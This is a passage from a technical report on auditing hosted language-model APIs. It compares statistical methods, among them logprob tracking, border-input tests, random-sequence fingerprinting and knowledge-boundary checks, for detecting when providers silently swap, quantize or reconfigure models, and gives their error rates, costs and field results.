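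The 20 endpoints that passed may still have differed from the published models. Together AI disclosed at the time that it quantized models, yet all its endpoints passed. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) The audit had almost no power to detect 8-bit storage in the two smaller models, so a pass could not rule it out. The results are more than two years old and the services have since changed, but the audit showed that hosts of the same published model could differ measurably, and that an outsider could detect this for less than a dollar per test.

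*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer queries, for testers who have the published weights. Testers request only one answer per prompt from the service and generate many from their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how highly the copy ranked each of its tokens, then find where the service's score falls among the copy's scores. If the two models are the same, the service's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from lowest to highest, so its positions over many prompts should be evenly spread. A standard statistical test checks whether they are.

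With the same number of queries, this method detected quantization, fine-tuning, hidden system prompts and replacement models more often than the MMD test did. It also works with ordinary user questions, each asked once, which a dishonest host would find harder to recognise than the same 25 prompts repeated ten times. But an auditor cannot use the method on a closed model, because the scores come from the reference model's probabilities.

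### What repeating the test does to the error rates

A test with 77.4% power misses 22.6% of changes. An auditor can miss fewer by repeating the test. If the auditor runs it three times with fresh answers and the results are independent, the chance that all three runs miss a change is 0.226³, or about 1.2%. But each run also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in three runs is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Requiring two alarms out of three lowers both error rates compared with a single run, but it misses far more changes than acting on any one alarm.

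| Rule for reporting a change | Changes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm in a single run | 22.6% | 5% |
| At least one alarm in three runs | 1.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two alarms in three runs | 13.0% | 0.7% |

The auditor has to choose the rule before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop after a reassuring run or keep testing until an alarm appears. In their audit of the Llama endpoints, Gao and colleagues set a strict threshold of 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the tests raised an alarm. When they combined results from several sets of prompts, they divided the threshold by the number of sets.

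Runs that use the same baseline are not fully independent. An unusual sample on audit day would affect every later comparison, so three false alarms in a row are more likely than calculated. Repeating the test also does not help when it cannot detect the change. With Gemma-2 9B at 8 bits, for example, three runs would raise at least one alarm about 17% of the time whether or not the host had compressed the model. Pooling the answers into one large test is usually better because it increases power without raising the false alarm rate. To monitor a model indefinitely, the auditor needs a sequential test with a tolerance (see "Deciding what a detected change, or the absence of one, means").

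### Comparing what the answers mean

Counting matching positions can also exaggerate small changes. If an update makes the model begin its answers with "Certainly", every later word moves along by one place and nearly all the matches disappear, although the answers mean the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Each answer's list is treated as a point in space, and the test checks whether the old and new points are distributed in the same way.

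Their system, Stability Monitor, sends a fixed set of prompts several times each. One round takes 800 requests, with only a few tokens in each. For every prompt, the system calculates the *energy distance* between the old points X and the new points Y:

energy distance = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

The bars stand for the distance between two points, and E again means an average over pairs. The formula is closely related to the MMD, but its signs are reversed because it uses distances instead of similarities. It is zero only if the two clouds have the same distribution, so it can detect changes in combinations that the count of matching positions misses. It can still miss a change that doesn't affect the embeddings, such as a difference in formatting that leaves the meaning the same.

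The system adds up the distances over all prompts and finds a p-value with the permutation test, shuffling old and new answers separately for each prompt. It repeats this every few hours and accumulates evidence until the total passes a set threshold.

To test their monitor, Leshin and colleagues ran a model on their own server and altered it while the monitor took hourly samples. They replaced the model with one from another family, upgraded it to a newer version, changed the serving software and reduced the precision from 16 to 8 bits. The monitor detected each of these changes at the next sample, but it took 18 samples to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised one alarm per change and none in between, which is encouraging. However, the paper gives neither a false alarm rate nor the statistical power for any kind of change, so an auditor could not yet say how much evidence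 a month without alarms provides that the model is unchanged.

The monitor also followed commercial hosts of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, nearly every sample from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while Moonshot's own endpoint showed no change. In December the monitor reported a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed.

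After each alarm, Stability Monitor uses the latest sample as its new baseline. That suits a customer who wants to know when the service last changed, but an auditor should also keep comparing new samples with the one from audit day. After a rollback like GPT-4o's, that comparison could show that the audited version was back, whereas a comparison with the new baseline would show only that the service had changed again.

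The fixed prompts are this test's main practical advantage over a cheaper method that Chauvin and colleagues proposed in 2026. That method uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so a tiny change in the model changes which one is more likely. The tester has to search for such prompts on each endpoint, and perhaps again after each change. The prompts also hardly carry over to other models. The odds that a prompt worked on one endpoint were 2.4 times higher if it had worked on another host's copy of the same model, but only 1.07 times higher if it had worked on a different model.

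With a fixed set of prompts, an auditor can take a baseline from any endpoint immediately, keep using the same prompts after an update, and compare several hosts on the same day. However, a fixed set requires more queries. It is also easier for a provider to recognise, so the auditor still needs the private prompts from the audit-day baseline.

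## Frequent checks that read one output token

A regulator checking hundreds of endpoints every hour needs a test that costs almost nothing to run. Chauvin and colleagues have built two that send very short prompts and read only the first token of each answer. *Logprob tracking* (2025) requires a service that returns log probabilities, while *B3IT* (Black-Box Border Input Tracking, 2026) also works on services that return only text.

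### Why one token can be enough

A model uses largely the same weights for every subject. Training it on medical advice adjusts nearly all of them slightly, including those that produce the first token after an unrelated prompt. Quantization also rounds weights throughout the model. Chauvin and colleagues therefore expected most updates to have a detectable effect on the answer to any prompt, and used the single letter "x" as their prompt.

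The change is usually too small to see in the text. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, an update that raises the leading score by 0.01 raises that token's probability at temperature 1 from 73.1% to 73.3%. A tester who sees only the chosen tokens would need about 800,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the update, with a 5% false alarm rate. But the update also moves the leading token's logprob from −0.3133 to −0.3106 in every answer. If the server's arithmetic gave the same result every time, a tester who could read the logprob would need only one answer from each version.

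### Logprob tracking

Since real servers are not steady, the tester sends "x" several times on both occasions. Each request asks for one token of output and the logprobs of the most likely candidates, of which services return between 5 and 20. The list of candidates can differ from one answer to the next. If a token is missing from a list, the tester gives it the lowest logprob on that list, because its real value cannot be higher. The tester then averages each token's logprob over the old answers and over the new ones, and calculates

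S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new averages for token i, and n is the number of different tokens seen. Averaging removes much of the server's noise. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

The tester reads the probabilities directly, so the random sampling that makes ordinary answers vary does not affect the test. The wording of the prompt also has little effect. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts and found that the longest, at about 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 1 percentage point over the shortest.

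The researchers built a benchmark, *TinyChange*, to measure how small a change the test can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, and they applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions were trained further on 1 to 512 examples, while others had a share of their weights pruned or random noise added to every weight. For the training examples, they chose real conversations with GPT-4 because text that resembles a model's usual output changes it in ways that are hard to spot. During the tests, they mixed their prompts with other users' messages to imitate the noise of a busy server.

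With ten answers from each version, logprob tracking achieved an AUC of 0.915, higher than both Model Equality Testing and re-running 100 algebra questions. Its lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The difference is clearer for the smallest changes. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with about 0.1% of the weights pruned, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and half the weights for Model Equality Testing.

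The 0.915 average does not show how often the method would detect real updates. It mixes single-example training with the removal of every weight, and TinyChange contains no quantized models or changed system prompts. The random noise resembles the rounding errors of quantization, so the method should also detect quantization, but the benchmark does not measure how well.

All the methods struggled with *LoRA*, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how little LoRA changed the model. In the smallest model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights about 3,000 times as much as one step of LoRA, and about as much as 256 LoRA steps. They used the same very low learning rate for both, so LoRA training at a higher rate would presumably be easier to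 detect. The difficulty still matters to auditors because LoRA is a convenient way for a host to customize a model it did not build.

At GPT-4.1's prices, logprob tracking costs $0.14 a year. This figure and the $146 for Model Equality Testing both cover one answer to each prompt every hour, which is one request for logprob tracking and 25 longer ones for Model Equality Testing. Collecting ten fresh answers to each prompt every hour would cost about ten times as much with either method. A tester can avoid that expense by comparing one day's hourly answers with another's, but would take longer to detect a change.

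### 189 endpoints over four months

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to find the 37 suspected changes of 2025. They sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by ten providers and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The suspected changes affected 29 of the endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
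| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

All but three of the suspected changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Some of the changes may not have involved new weights. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts numbers to text. Two changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so there were probably 35 separate events.

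In June and July 2025, the researchers contacted some of the providers about changes detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Even with good evidence of a change, an outsider may learn nothing about its cause unless the provider has a duty to explain it.

The alarm rule was much stricter than the benchmark results suggest. The researchers could not confirm when a model had really changed, so they set the threshold high to avoid false alarms. They compared each 24 hours of answers with the next 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means the probability of a typical token on the list had risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would produce a far smaller S, so the rule would miss it. The rule would also miss a gradual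 change over several weeks. Comparing each day's answers with the audit-day baseline as well would catch that kind of change without extra queries.

The absence of alarms on OpenAI's endpoints is moderately reassuring. If they had changed as often as the average endpoint in the study, we would expect about six alarms. But even if each endpoint had 0.43 large changes per year, there would be a 5% chance of detecting none, and the study gives no estimate for small changes. The result still helps to interpret OpenAI's system_fingerprint field, which took 129 different values for gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in two months of 2026. Logprob tracking had found no change in that version from June to December 2025. The periods do not overlap, but the contrast suggests that most new values come from infrastructure changes.

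### Prompts on which two tokens tie

B3IT works without logprobs by using prompts on which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts *border inputs*. At a very low temperature, the output on a border input is extremely sensitive to model updates, while the output on a prompt with one clearly most likely token reveals almost nothing about them.

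With only two tokens in the running, let g be the gap between their scores and T the temperature. The probability of the first token is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

Suppose that an update widens the gap by 0.01. The table shows the first token's probability before and after the update.

| Temperature | Tie (gap of 0) | Clear winner (gap of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
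| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | practically 100% both times |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | practically 100% both times |

A lower temperature magnifies the gap between the tokens' scores. If the tokens were tied, the update creates a gap, and at a low enough temperature even a tiny gap determines every answer. If one token already had a higher score, the model was already outputting it nearly every time, so a slightly larger gap doesn't visibly change the output.

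The same result follows from comparing the signal with the noise. A small change δ in the gap alters P by about δP(1 − P)/T. That is the signal. The noise comes from the random draw, because a single answer either is the first token or is not, and the variance of such a draw is P(1 − P). Squaring the signal and dividing by the variance gives

signal-to-noise ratio = δ² P(1 − P) / T²

The number of answers a tester needs is inversely proportional to this ratio. With a tie, P is one half at every temperature, so the ratio is δ²/(4T²). Halving the temperature quadruples the ratio, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

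When one token is clearly the most likely, P(1 − P) is roughly exp(−g/T) at low temperatures. This shrinks much faster than T² as the temperature falls, so the ratio falls towards zero. For a gap g of 1, exp(−g/T)/T² is about 0.0045 at a temperature of 0.1 and less than 0.000001 at 0.05.

Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version, which covers any number of tokens and small changes to the model's weights in any direction, except changes that move all the tied scores by exactly the same amount. A random change has no chance of doing that.

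Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur because the scores could be any real numbers. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to computers rounding the scores and to slight variation between runs on a server, which can put either of two nearly equal tokens ahead. At temperature 0 this variation is the only source of randomness, so the theory's even split is an idealization. A move to different chips could break a tie, or alter how often each token is chosen, without any change to the weights.

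### Comparing which tokens appear

To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts to the endpoint, three times each at temperature 0, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are evenly tied, three tries produce both 75% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues show that three tries require the fewest requests per border input found, unless more than three quarters of the prompts are border inputs. The tester then repeats each chosen prompt, 50 times in Chauvin and colleagues' experiments, to record which tokens tied on audit day.

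The simplest later test is to send the prompt again and report a change if any token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. If k tokens tie and each is equally likely, with n₁ baseline answers and n₂ new ones,

false alarm rate ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

Each term limits the chance that one set of answers happens to leave out at least one of the tied tokens. For changes that the test should catch,

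miss rate ≤ p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂

where p₁ is the share of the old tied tokens that still tie, and p₂ is the share of the new tied tokens that were tied before. The test can miss a change only if every answer, old and new, happens to be a token that both versions produce.

If two tokens were equally likely on audit day and the update makes the model always output one of them, p₁ is 1/2 and p₂ is 1. With 50 baseline answers, the chance of missing the change is less than one in a quadrillion, so nearly all the risk is of false alarms. If the model has not changed and the tester asks for three new answers, the chance that all three are the same token, causing a false alarm, is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. With ten new answers, it is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

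No other test could do much better in this two-token case. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the two error rates of any test add up to at least 2^−(n+1) when it uses n answers from each version. The limits above add up to ten times that minimum, and one more answer from each version halves both figures.

### Five prompts instead of one

Chauvin and colleagues found that ten answers to each of five prompts detected changes better than 50 answers to one prompt. They settled on five prompts with three answers each, or 15 requests per test. The simple rule would not work with so few answers. If each prompt has a 25% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of the five gives a false alarm is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

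They therefore score each prompt and average the five scores. The score is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new frequencies. If the baseline was split evenly between two tokens, three identical new answers score 0.5, because one token has gone from 50% to 100% and the other from 50% to 0%. Two of one token and one of the other score 0.17. If the model has changed so that it always returns the same one of the two tokens, the prompt scores 0.5 every time. An answer that never appeared in the baseline can push the score higher.

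An unchanged model can reach an average of 0.5 only if all five prompts give three identical answers. The chance of that is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so averaging cuts the false alarm rate from 76% to 0.1% with the same 15 requests. However, a change that breaks only four of the five ties will often stay below this threshold. Lowering the threshold so that four sets of identical answers are enough would catch it, but would raise the false alarm rate to 1.6%. These rates assume even splits and independent answers, so an auditor should check them by repeating the test on audit day.

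An hourly test would still raise about nine false alarms a year on each endpoint, so the tester should wait for several alarms in a row before acting. Later sections cover how to do this and what to do next (see "Deciding what a detected change, or the absence of one, means").

### Accuracy and cost of B3IT

The 2026 study used an extended version of TinyChange with nine models and some even smaller changes. B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.9, close to that of logprob tracking. Its AUC was still 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step. The table combines both studies' results, with costs for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

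| Method | Study | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 2025 | 0.670 | $146 |
| B3IT | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature 0 | 2026 | 0.61 | about $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature 0 | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |

B3IT and logprob tracking cost about the same per request. B3IT's total is $2.20 and logprob tracking's is $0.14 because B3IT sends 15 requests every hour and logprob tracking sends one. Logprobs are still preferable where a service offers them, because the tester does not have to search for ties and can use the same prompt on every endpoint.

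The search for border inputs is usually short. Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 endpoints covering 78 models, using at most 2,000 prompts per endpoint. They found at least one border input for 78% of the endpoints and at least five for 69%. They left out expensive endpoints, so these shares may not apply to the most capable models. The result can also depend on the host. In an earlier search, they found many ties for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's service but none on Amazon's Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests.

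Ties can also help confirm a rollback. If an update breaks all five ties and they later reappear, the audited version has probably returned, since a different version would be unlikely to have the same five ties. While the ties are broken, the old prompts are of little use, because a second update may leave the same token most likely for each prompt, and the tester would see no difference. To follow later updates, the auditor needs a new set of ties as well as the old one.

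### Eight lasting changes in 23 days

In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues ran B3IT on 93 commercial endpoints. They found border inputs on 53 and tested these once a day for 23 days. To avoid reacting to chance, they counted a change only if the average score stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition.

This is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate is not evidence that providers now change their models more often. The four-day rule would have missed an incident as short as Grok's 16 hours of faulty instructions in July 2025.

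Public documentation from the host Together AI confirmed one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which, judging by the names, has twice as many parameters. The documentation describes the two models as having the same lineage. Under Together AI's policy, requests are not redirected automatically if, for example, the new model behaves very differently or changes to its safety policy noticeably affect its answers. Customers then get two weeks to switch for themselves. Together AI evidently considered this change small enough to redirect automatically, but a customer could learn very little about the new model from a safety audit of the old one.

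According to the changelog, Together AI had also redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 six days earlier. B3IT found changes in DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that these hosts may have made a similar swap. The causes of the remaining five changes are unknown.

### Services that do not allow the test

Most services do not return logprobs. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, and only 164 (23%) returned them. These included all of xAI's available models and several of OpenAI's, such as the GPT-4.1 series.

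Some services require more than one token of output. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own service. Bruckner (2026) encountered the same minimum at several vendors while collecting one-word answers from 165 models for *One Token Is Enough*. At the prices above, 16 tokens cost about 12 times as much as one, but hourly logprob tracking would still cost less than $2 a year.

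Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem. If a service hides a model's reasoning, the first visible token comes after dozens or thousands of hidden ones and varies with them. Chauvin and colleagues could not apply B3IT to two of OpenAI's open models on Bedrock for this reason. On some endpoints, B3IT worked only if they paid for up to 256 tokens of reasoning with each query.

Reasoning cannot always be turned off. Bruckner found 14 combinations of model and host in which at least some answers included reasoning despite an instruction to disable it. Several flagship chat services charged for 40 to 60 tokens per one-word answer without showing any reasoning. Bruckner excluded these services because outsiders could not tell whether the visible word was the first one the model generated, though regulators often care most about these models.

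For such services, an auditor can ask questions with a few possible answers and allow the model more room to reply. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to choose from fixed sets of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to have favourites, and the favourites differ between models. Each test puts five questions to the service 50 times each at temperature 1 and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and the five are combined as follows:

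C = average of tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(C)/π

where pⱼ is the p-value for question j. A single clear difference can decide the result. If four questions show nothing unusual (p = 0.5) and the fifth has a p-value of 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues' test correctly decided whether a model was genuine more than 99.5% of the time for four models whose costs they analysed, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. That figure is averaged over the genuine model and 15 substitutes. Each test cost between $0.003 and $0.048, so running it daily would cost roughly $1 to $18 a year. They designed it to compare a reseller with the developer's own service, but an auditor could use it to compare the deployed model with answers stored on audit day. The evidence for that use is weaker, because every substitute was a different model or a different release.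 Logprob tracking and B3IT can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that this test can. It does react to some changed settings, which an auditor would usually want to know about.

### Changes that leave the first token alone

Some changes to a service do not affect the first token. For example, Chauvin and colleagues describe a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. They consider such changes rare, which is probably right for changes to the weights. But a safety audit also depends on filters and tools. A filter that blocks requests about biological weapons does not block the letter "x", so a provider could remove it without changing the results of any test in this section. The same is true of a filter that checks finished answers.

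Faults that affect only a few requests are also hard to catch. If Anthropic's routing error struck at random, a tester checking once an hour would have encountered it about once every five days at its initial rate.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could look for the test, since few customers send a lone "x" every hour, and answer it with the old model or stored logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues reply that storing logprobs for every possible prompt would take too much memory, and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The tester can also use less conspicuous prompts. Length hardly affects logprob tracking, so ordinary sentences of about 30 tokens would work as well, for about $1 a year. B3IT may be able to use ordinary requests too. It recognizes a border input by getting more than one answer when it repeats the input. When Bruckner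 sent everyday requests, such as naming a random animal, three times each at temperature 0, roughly one in ten got more than one answer from the same host.

An auditor who runs either test every hour should also resend the stored harmful and harmless prompts on a slower schedule, perhaps weekly, and immediately after an alarm. The hourly test is good at detecting changes to the weights, and the stored prompts can reveal a missing filter.

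## Matching a service to a library of models already assessed

The tests in the last two sections compare a service with either its own earlier answers or a copy of one model. If a regulator has neither for a new chatbot, it has to look for a match in its library of fingerprints.

Richardeau and colleagues designed a method, FLIPS, to search a library of already assessed models for the one behind a service. Two of the researchers work at PEReN, the French state's office of experts on digital regulation. If the regulator finds a match, it reuses the earlier results. Otherwise it evaluates the service in full and adds it to the library.

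Researchers test this matching in two ways. In a *closed-set* test, the configuration is always in the library, and the method only has to identify it. In an *open-set* test, some configurations are missing, and the method also has to detect when no entry matches. Closed-set scores are higher, but a regulator always works under open-set conditions, since anyone can create an unseen configuration by writing a new system prompt.

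### Recognising the model behind a service

Asking a service which model it runs does not work well. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) asked open models this question, and several named a competitor's model, usually because their makers had trained them on its output. A wrong answer can still help identify a model if the model always gives the same one.

LLMmap sends eight queries, which include questions about the model's origin and harmful requests that provoke a refusal. A small neural network then compares the answers with those of known models. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on answers collected under many system prompts and sampling settings, so that it would learn to ignore those differences. It identified the right model among 42 candidates 95.3% of the time. For models added to the library after training, it was right 81.2% of the time. A separate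 check for models missing from the library was right just over 82% of the time.

Fixed queries can fail on specialised services, such as a medical chatbot that may refuse to complete computer code. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, therefore write questions to suit the service's subject and use the service's answers as the starting point for comparing candidates. In tests with 27 models and 18 system prompts, their method identified the right model 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more than an earlier method.

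Both methods ignore how the provider has configured the model, as do the fingerprints that developers use to detect stolen models (see "What to define and record at the time of the audit").

### Asking for random sequences

FLIPS is meant to identify the exact configuration, including the system prompt, the temperature and the precision. It works in five steps:

1. The regulator chooses two words, such as "car" and "sun", and asks the service for a random sequence of 500 of them.
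2. Software turns the answer into bits, so that "carsunsuncar" becomes 0110.
3. The software computes 57 statistics of the bits. Thirty-one come from a suite that the US standards agency NIST published for testing the random number generators used in cryptography. They measure, for instance, the balance between zeros and ones. Another 25 describe how each bit depends on the few before it and how the sequence begins, and the last is its length.
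4. A classifier turns the statistics into a probability for each configuration in the library. After combining the probabilities from all the answers, the software picks a model. A second classifier, trained only on that model's configurations, then chooses among them.
5. A detector for unseen configurations checks how decisive the result was, for example by the gap between the best and second-best candidates. If the result is too indecisive, the service counts as unseen.

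To combine n answers, the software gives each configuration k the score

sₖ = Σᵢ log p(k | xᵢ)

where xᵢ stands for the statistics of answer i and p is the classifier's probability. Weak evidence adds up quickly this way. If every answer favoured one configuration over another by only 60 to 40, 32 answers would favour it by 1.5³², or about 430,000 to 1. Real answers do not all point the same way, so the method still makes many mistakes.

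The detector is harder to build because a regulator has no examples of unknown configurations to train it on. Richardeau and colleagues hid some of the known configurations in turn and trained the detector to notice them. They set its threshold so that it flagged half of the hidden ones.

### Why poor randomness identifies a model

To write a good random sequence, a model would have to give the two words almost equal probability at every step and let the random draw decide between them, but models rarely do this. Richardeau and colleagues found that, for most pairs of words, the model made one word more than twice as probable as the other at over three quarters of the steps.

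The word the model favours depends on the weights, the system prompt and the words already written. The temperature determines how often it picks the word it favours. A change to any of these slightly changes the pattern. Suppose one configuration switches from one word to the other 55% of the time and another 60%. In a single sequence of 500 words, chance moves the switching rate by about 2.2 percentage points, so the two are hard to tell apart. Over 32 sequences, chance moves the average by only 0.4 points, and the difference is obvious.

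FLIPS relies on differences in bias between configurations, and the size of the bias matters little. Models produce better random sequences with the symbols 0 and 1 than with other pairs, perhaps because binary sequences are common in their training data. Yet FLIPS identified configurations about as often with 0 and 1 (75.5%) as with the other pairs (76.1%).

Methods that use much shorter answers have the same weakness. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten questions in four languages, such as a random number from 1 to 100. In the median case, a single answer made up 71% of the replies. Bruckner then used the replies to check whether an endpoint ran the model it claimed. When the check was set so that its two error rates were equal, it accepted 7.3% of impostors and rejected 7.3% of genuine models. Sampling a model cost about $0.21. The check was less reliable across hosts.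 Among 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, 10 differed as much as different models do. Some of those hosts may have altered the model, but the answers alone cannot show whether they did.

### The test on 237 configurations

Richardeau and colleagues built their library from 25 open models, running each at four temperatures and with four system prompts. They added quantized versions of four models and versions of five with refusals disabled, for a total of 237 configurations. They collected about 300 training sequences from each configuration.

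In the closed-set test, FLIPS identified the right configuration 60.1% of the time with 8 queries, 76.6% with 32 and 82.6% with 64. A random guess would be right 0.4% of the time. LLMmap, retrained on the same configurations, reached at most 33.4%, and its accuracy barely changed between 4 and 8 queries. The comparison favours FLIPS somewhat, because LLMmap had only 40 training examples per configuration and was not designed for this task.

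Older summaries of FLIPS may quote a much higher figure from the first version of the paper, 96.2% with eight queries. That result came from a data error. Some of the NIST tests return no value for certain sequences, and the software had filled each gap with an average for the same configuration, test data included, which in effect gave the classifier the answer. Without this error, the original method scored 24.6%. Other researchers reported the error, and Richardeau and colleagues improved the method before publishing the current results.

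FLIPS almost never mistakes one model for another. It has more trouble distinguishing configurations of the same model that differ in their system prompt or quantization. It recognised a prompt that told the model to be an "evil trusted confidant" 86.2% of the time, but it recognised two prompts that differed only in whether the user was conservative or liberal just 57.3% and 55.0% of the time. Without a system prompt and at temperature 1, it recognised 4-bit versions 86.6% of the time and 8-bit versions 60.7%. These results are encouraging because the changes it recognised more often, a harmful prompt and heavy compression, are more likely to invalidate an audit. But it recognised the models with disabled refusals only 75.4% of the time.

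The researchers ran all the models on their own servers, so these figures do not reflect the effects of a commercial service's filters and hardware changes. They also assumed that providers are honest, an assumption discussed in "Proof of identity from inside the provider's systems".

### A regulator's caseload

For the open-set test, Richardeau and colleagues removed 23 of the 237 configurations from the library. With 32 queries, FLIPS flagged 41.1% of the samples from the missing configurations as unseen. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that were actually unseen, was only 22.9%, compared with 9.6% for flagging at random.

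Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 services, and 96 of them run a configuration missing from its library. At these rates, it would get roughly the following results.

| What the service runs | Result of the check | Services | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen configuration | Flagged as unseen | 39 | Evaluates it, correctly |
| Unseen configuration | Matched to a library entry | 57 | Reuses results that belong to another configuration |
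| Known configuration | Flagged as unseen | 133 | Repeats an evaluation it did not need |
| Known configuration | Matched to the right entry | 620 | Reuses the right results |
| Known configuration | Matched to the wrong entry | 151 | Reuses results that belong to another configuration |

The 133 false flags waste money, but the new evaluation corrects the mistake. Passing the 57 unseen services is the dangerous error, because each is given another configuration's safety results and nothing prompts anyone to look at it again. The 151 known services matched to the wrong entry have the same problem. Altogether, 208 of the 828 services that passed, or about one in four, would carry the wrong results.

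Many of these mistakes would do little harm. For 90.9% of the samples from configurations missing from the library, the closest entry differed in a single attribute. It may not matter much if that difference is a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1.0, but it could also be a system prompt that frees the model "from all ethics".

This closeness also makes unseen configurations hard to detect. When Richardeau and colleagues also removed configurations closely related to the missing ones from the library, the detector's AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.85. A regulator is therefore more likely to notice an entirely new model than a new prompt on a familiar one.

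The precision depends heavily on how complete the library is. If half of the 1,000 services ran unseen configurations and the detector behaved as before, about 74% of its flags would be correct. That is a higher share than before, but about 295 unseen services would pass instead of 57. A regulator starting with a small library should expect results closer to this second case, and should not take high precision as a sign that its library works.

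One remedy is to accept only confident matches. In the closed-set test, a regulator that insisted on 99% precision could still have identified 42% of the samples, and could have sent more queries to the rest. But that test included no unseen configurations, so the regulator should also check behaviour directly. Before reusing an assessment, it can send the service some of the harmful and harmless prompts stored with the matching entry and compare the answers. If the service differs only in a setting that hardly affects safety, it will probably pass, and the regulator can reasonably reuse the assessment. If the service uses a prompt that tells the model to ignore its ethics, the comparison will probably reveal the change at once.

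### Checking a claim about one model

Many services state which model they offer, so a regulator may only need to check that claim. A false alarm is more serious here because it amounts to accusing an honest company of fraud. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed *knowledge-boundary fingerprinting*, the method in *KBF*, to keep false accusations rare.

KBF uses questions about obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Common facts do not distinguish models, because most models give the same answer. If a fact is too obscure, a model's answer changes from one attempt to the next. KBF therefore uses questions between these extremes, which the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and other models often answer differently. The tester asks the genuine model to propose such questions and keeps those it answers the same way under different settings.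 The tester usually also drops any question to which a cheap model gives the same answer.

The tester then puts the questions to the genuine model again and counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on about 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3%. Because that figure could be low by luck, KBF uses the highest rate that is compatible with it at 99% confidence, which is about 4.4%. Call this limit p₀. If a service that claims to run the model contradicts k of n stored answers, the tester calculates

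p = Pr(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

and flags the service if p is below 0.05. With 224 usable answers, the service would need at least 16 contradictions, more than five times as many as the genuine model gave.

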